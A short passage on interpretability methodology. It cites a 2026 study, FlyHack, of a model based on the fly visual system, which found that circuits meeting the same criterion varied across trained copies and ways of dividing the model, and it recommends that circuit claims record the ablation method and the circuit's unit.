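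In *FlyHack* (2026), a study of a model based on the wiring of the fly's visual system, different trained copies of the model and different ways of dividing it into parts led to different circuits that met the same criterion. The record for a claim about a circuit should therefore also specify the ablation method and whether the circuit consists of heads, neurons or connections.
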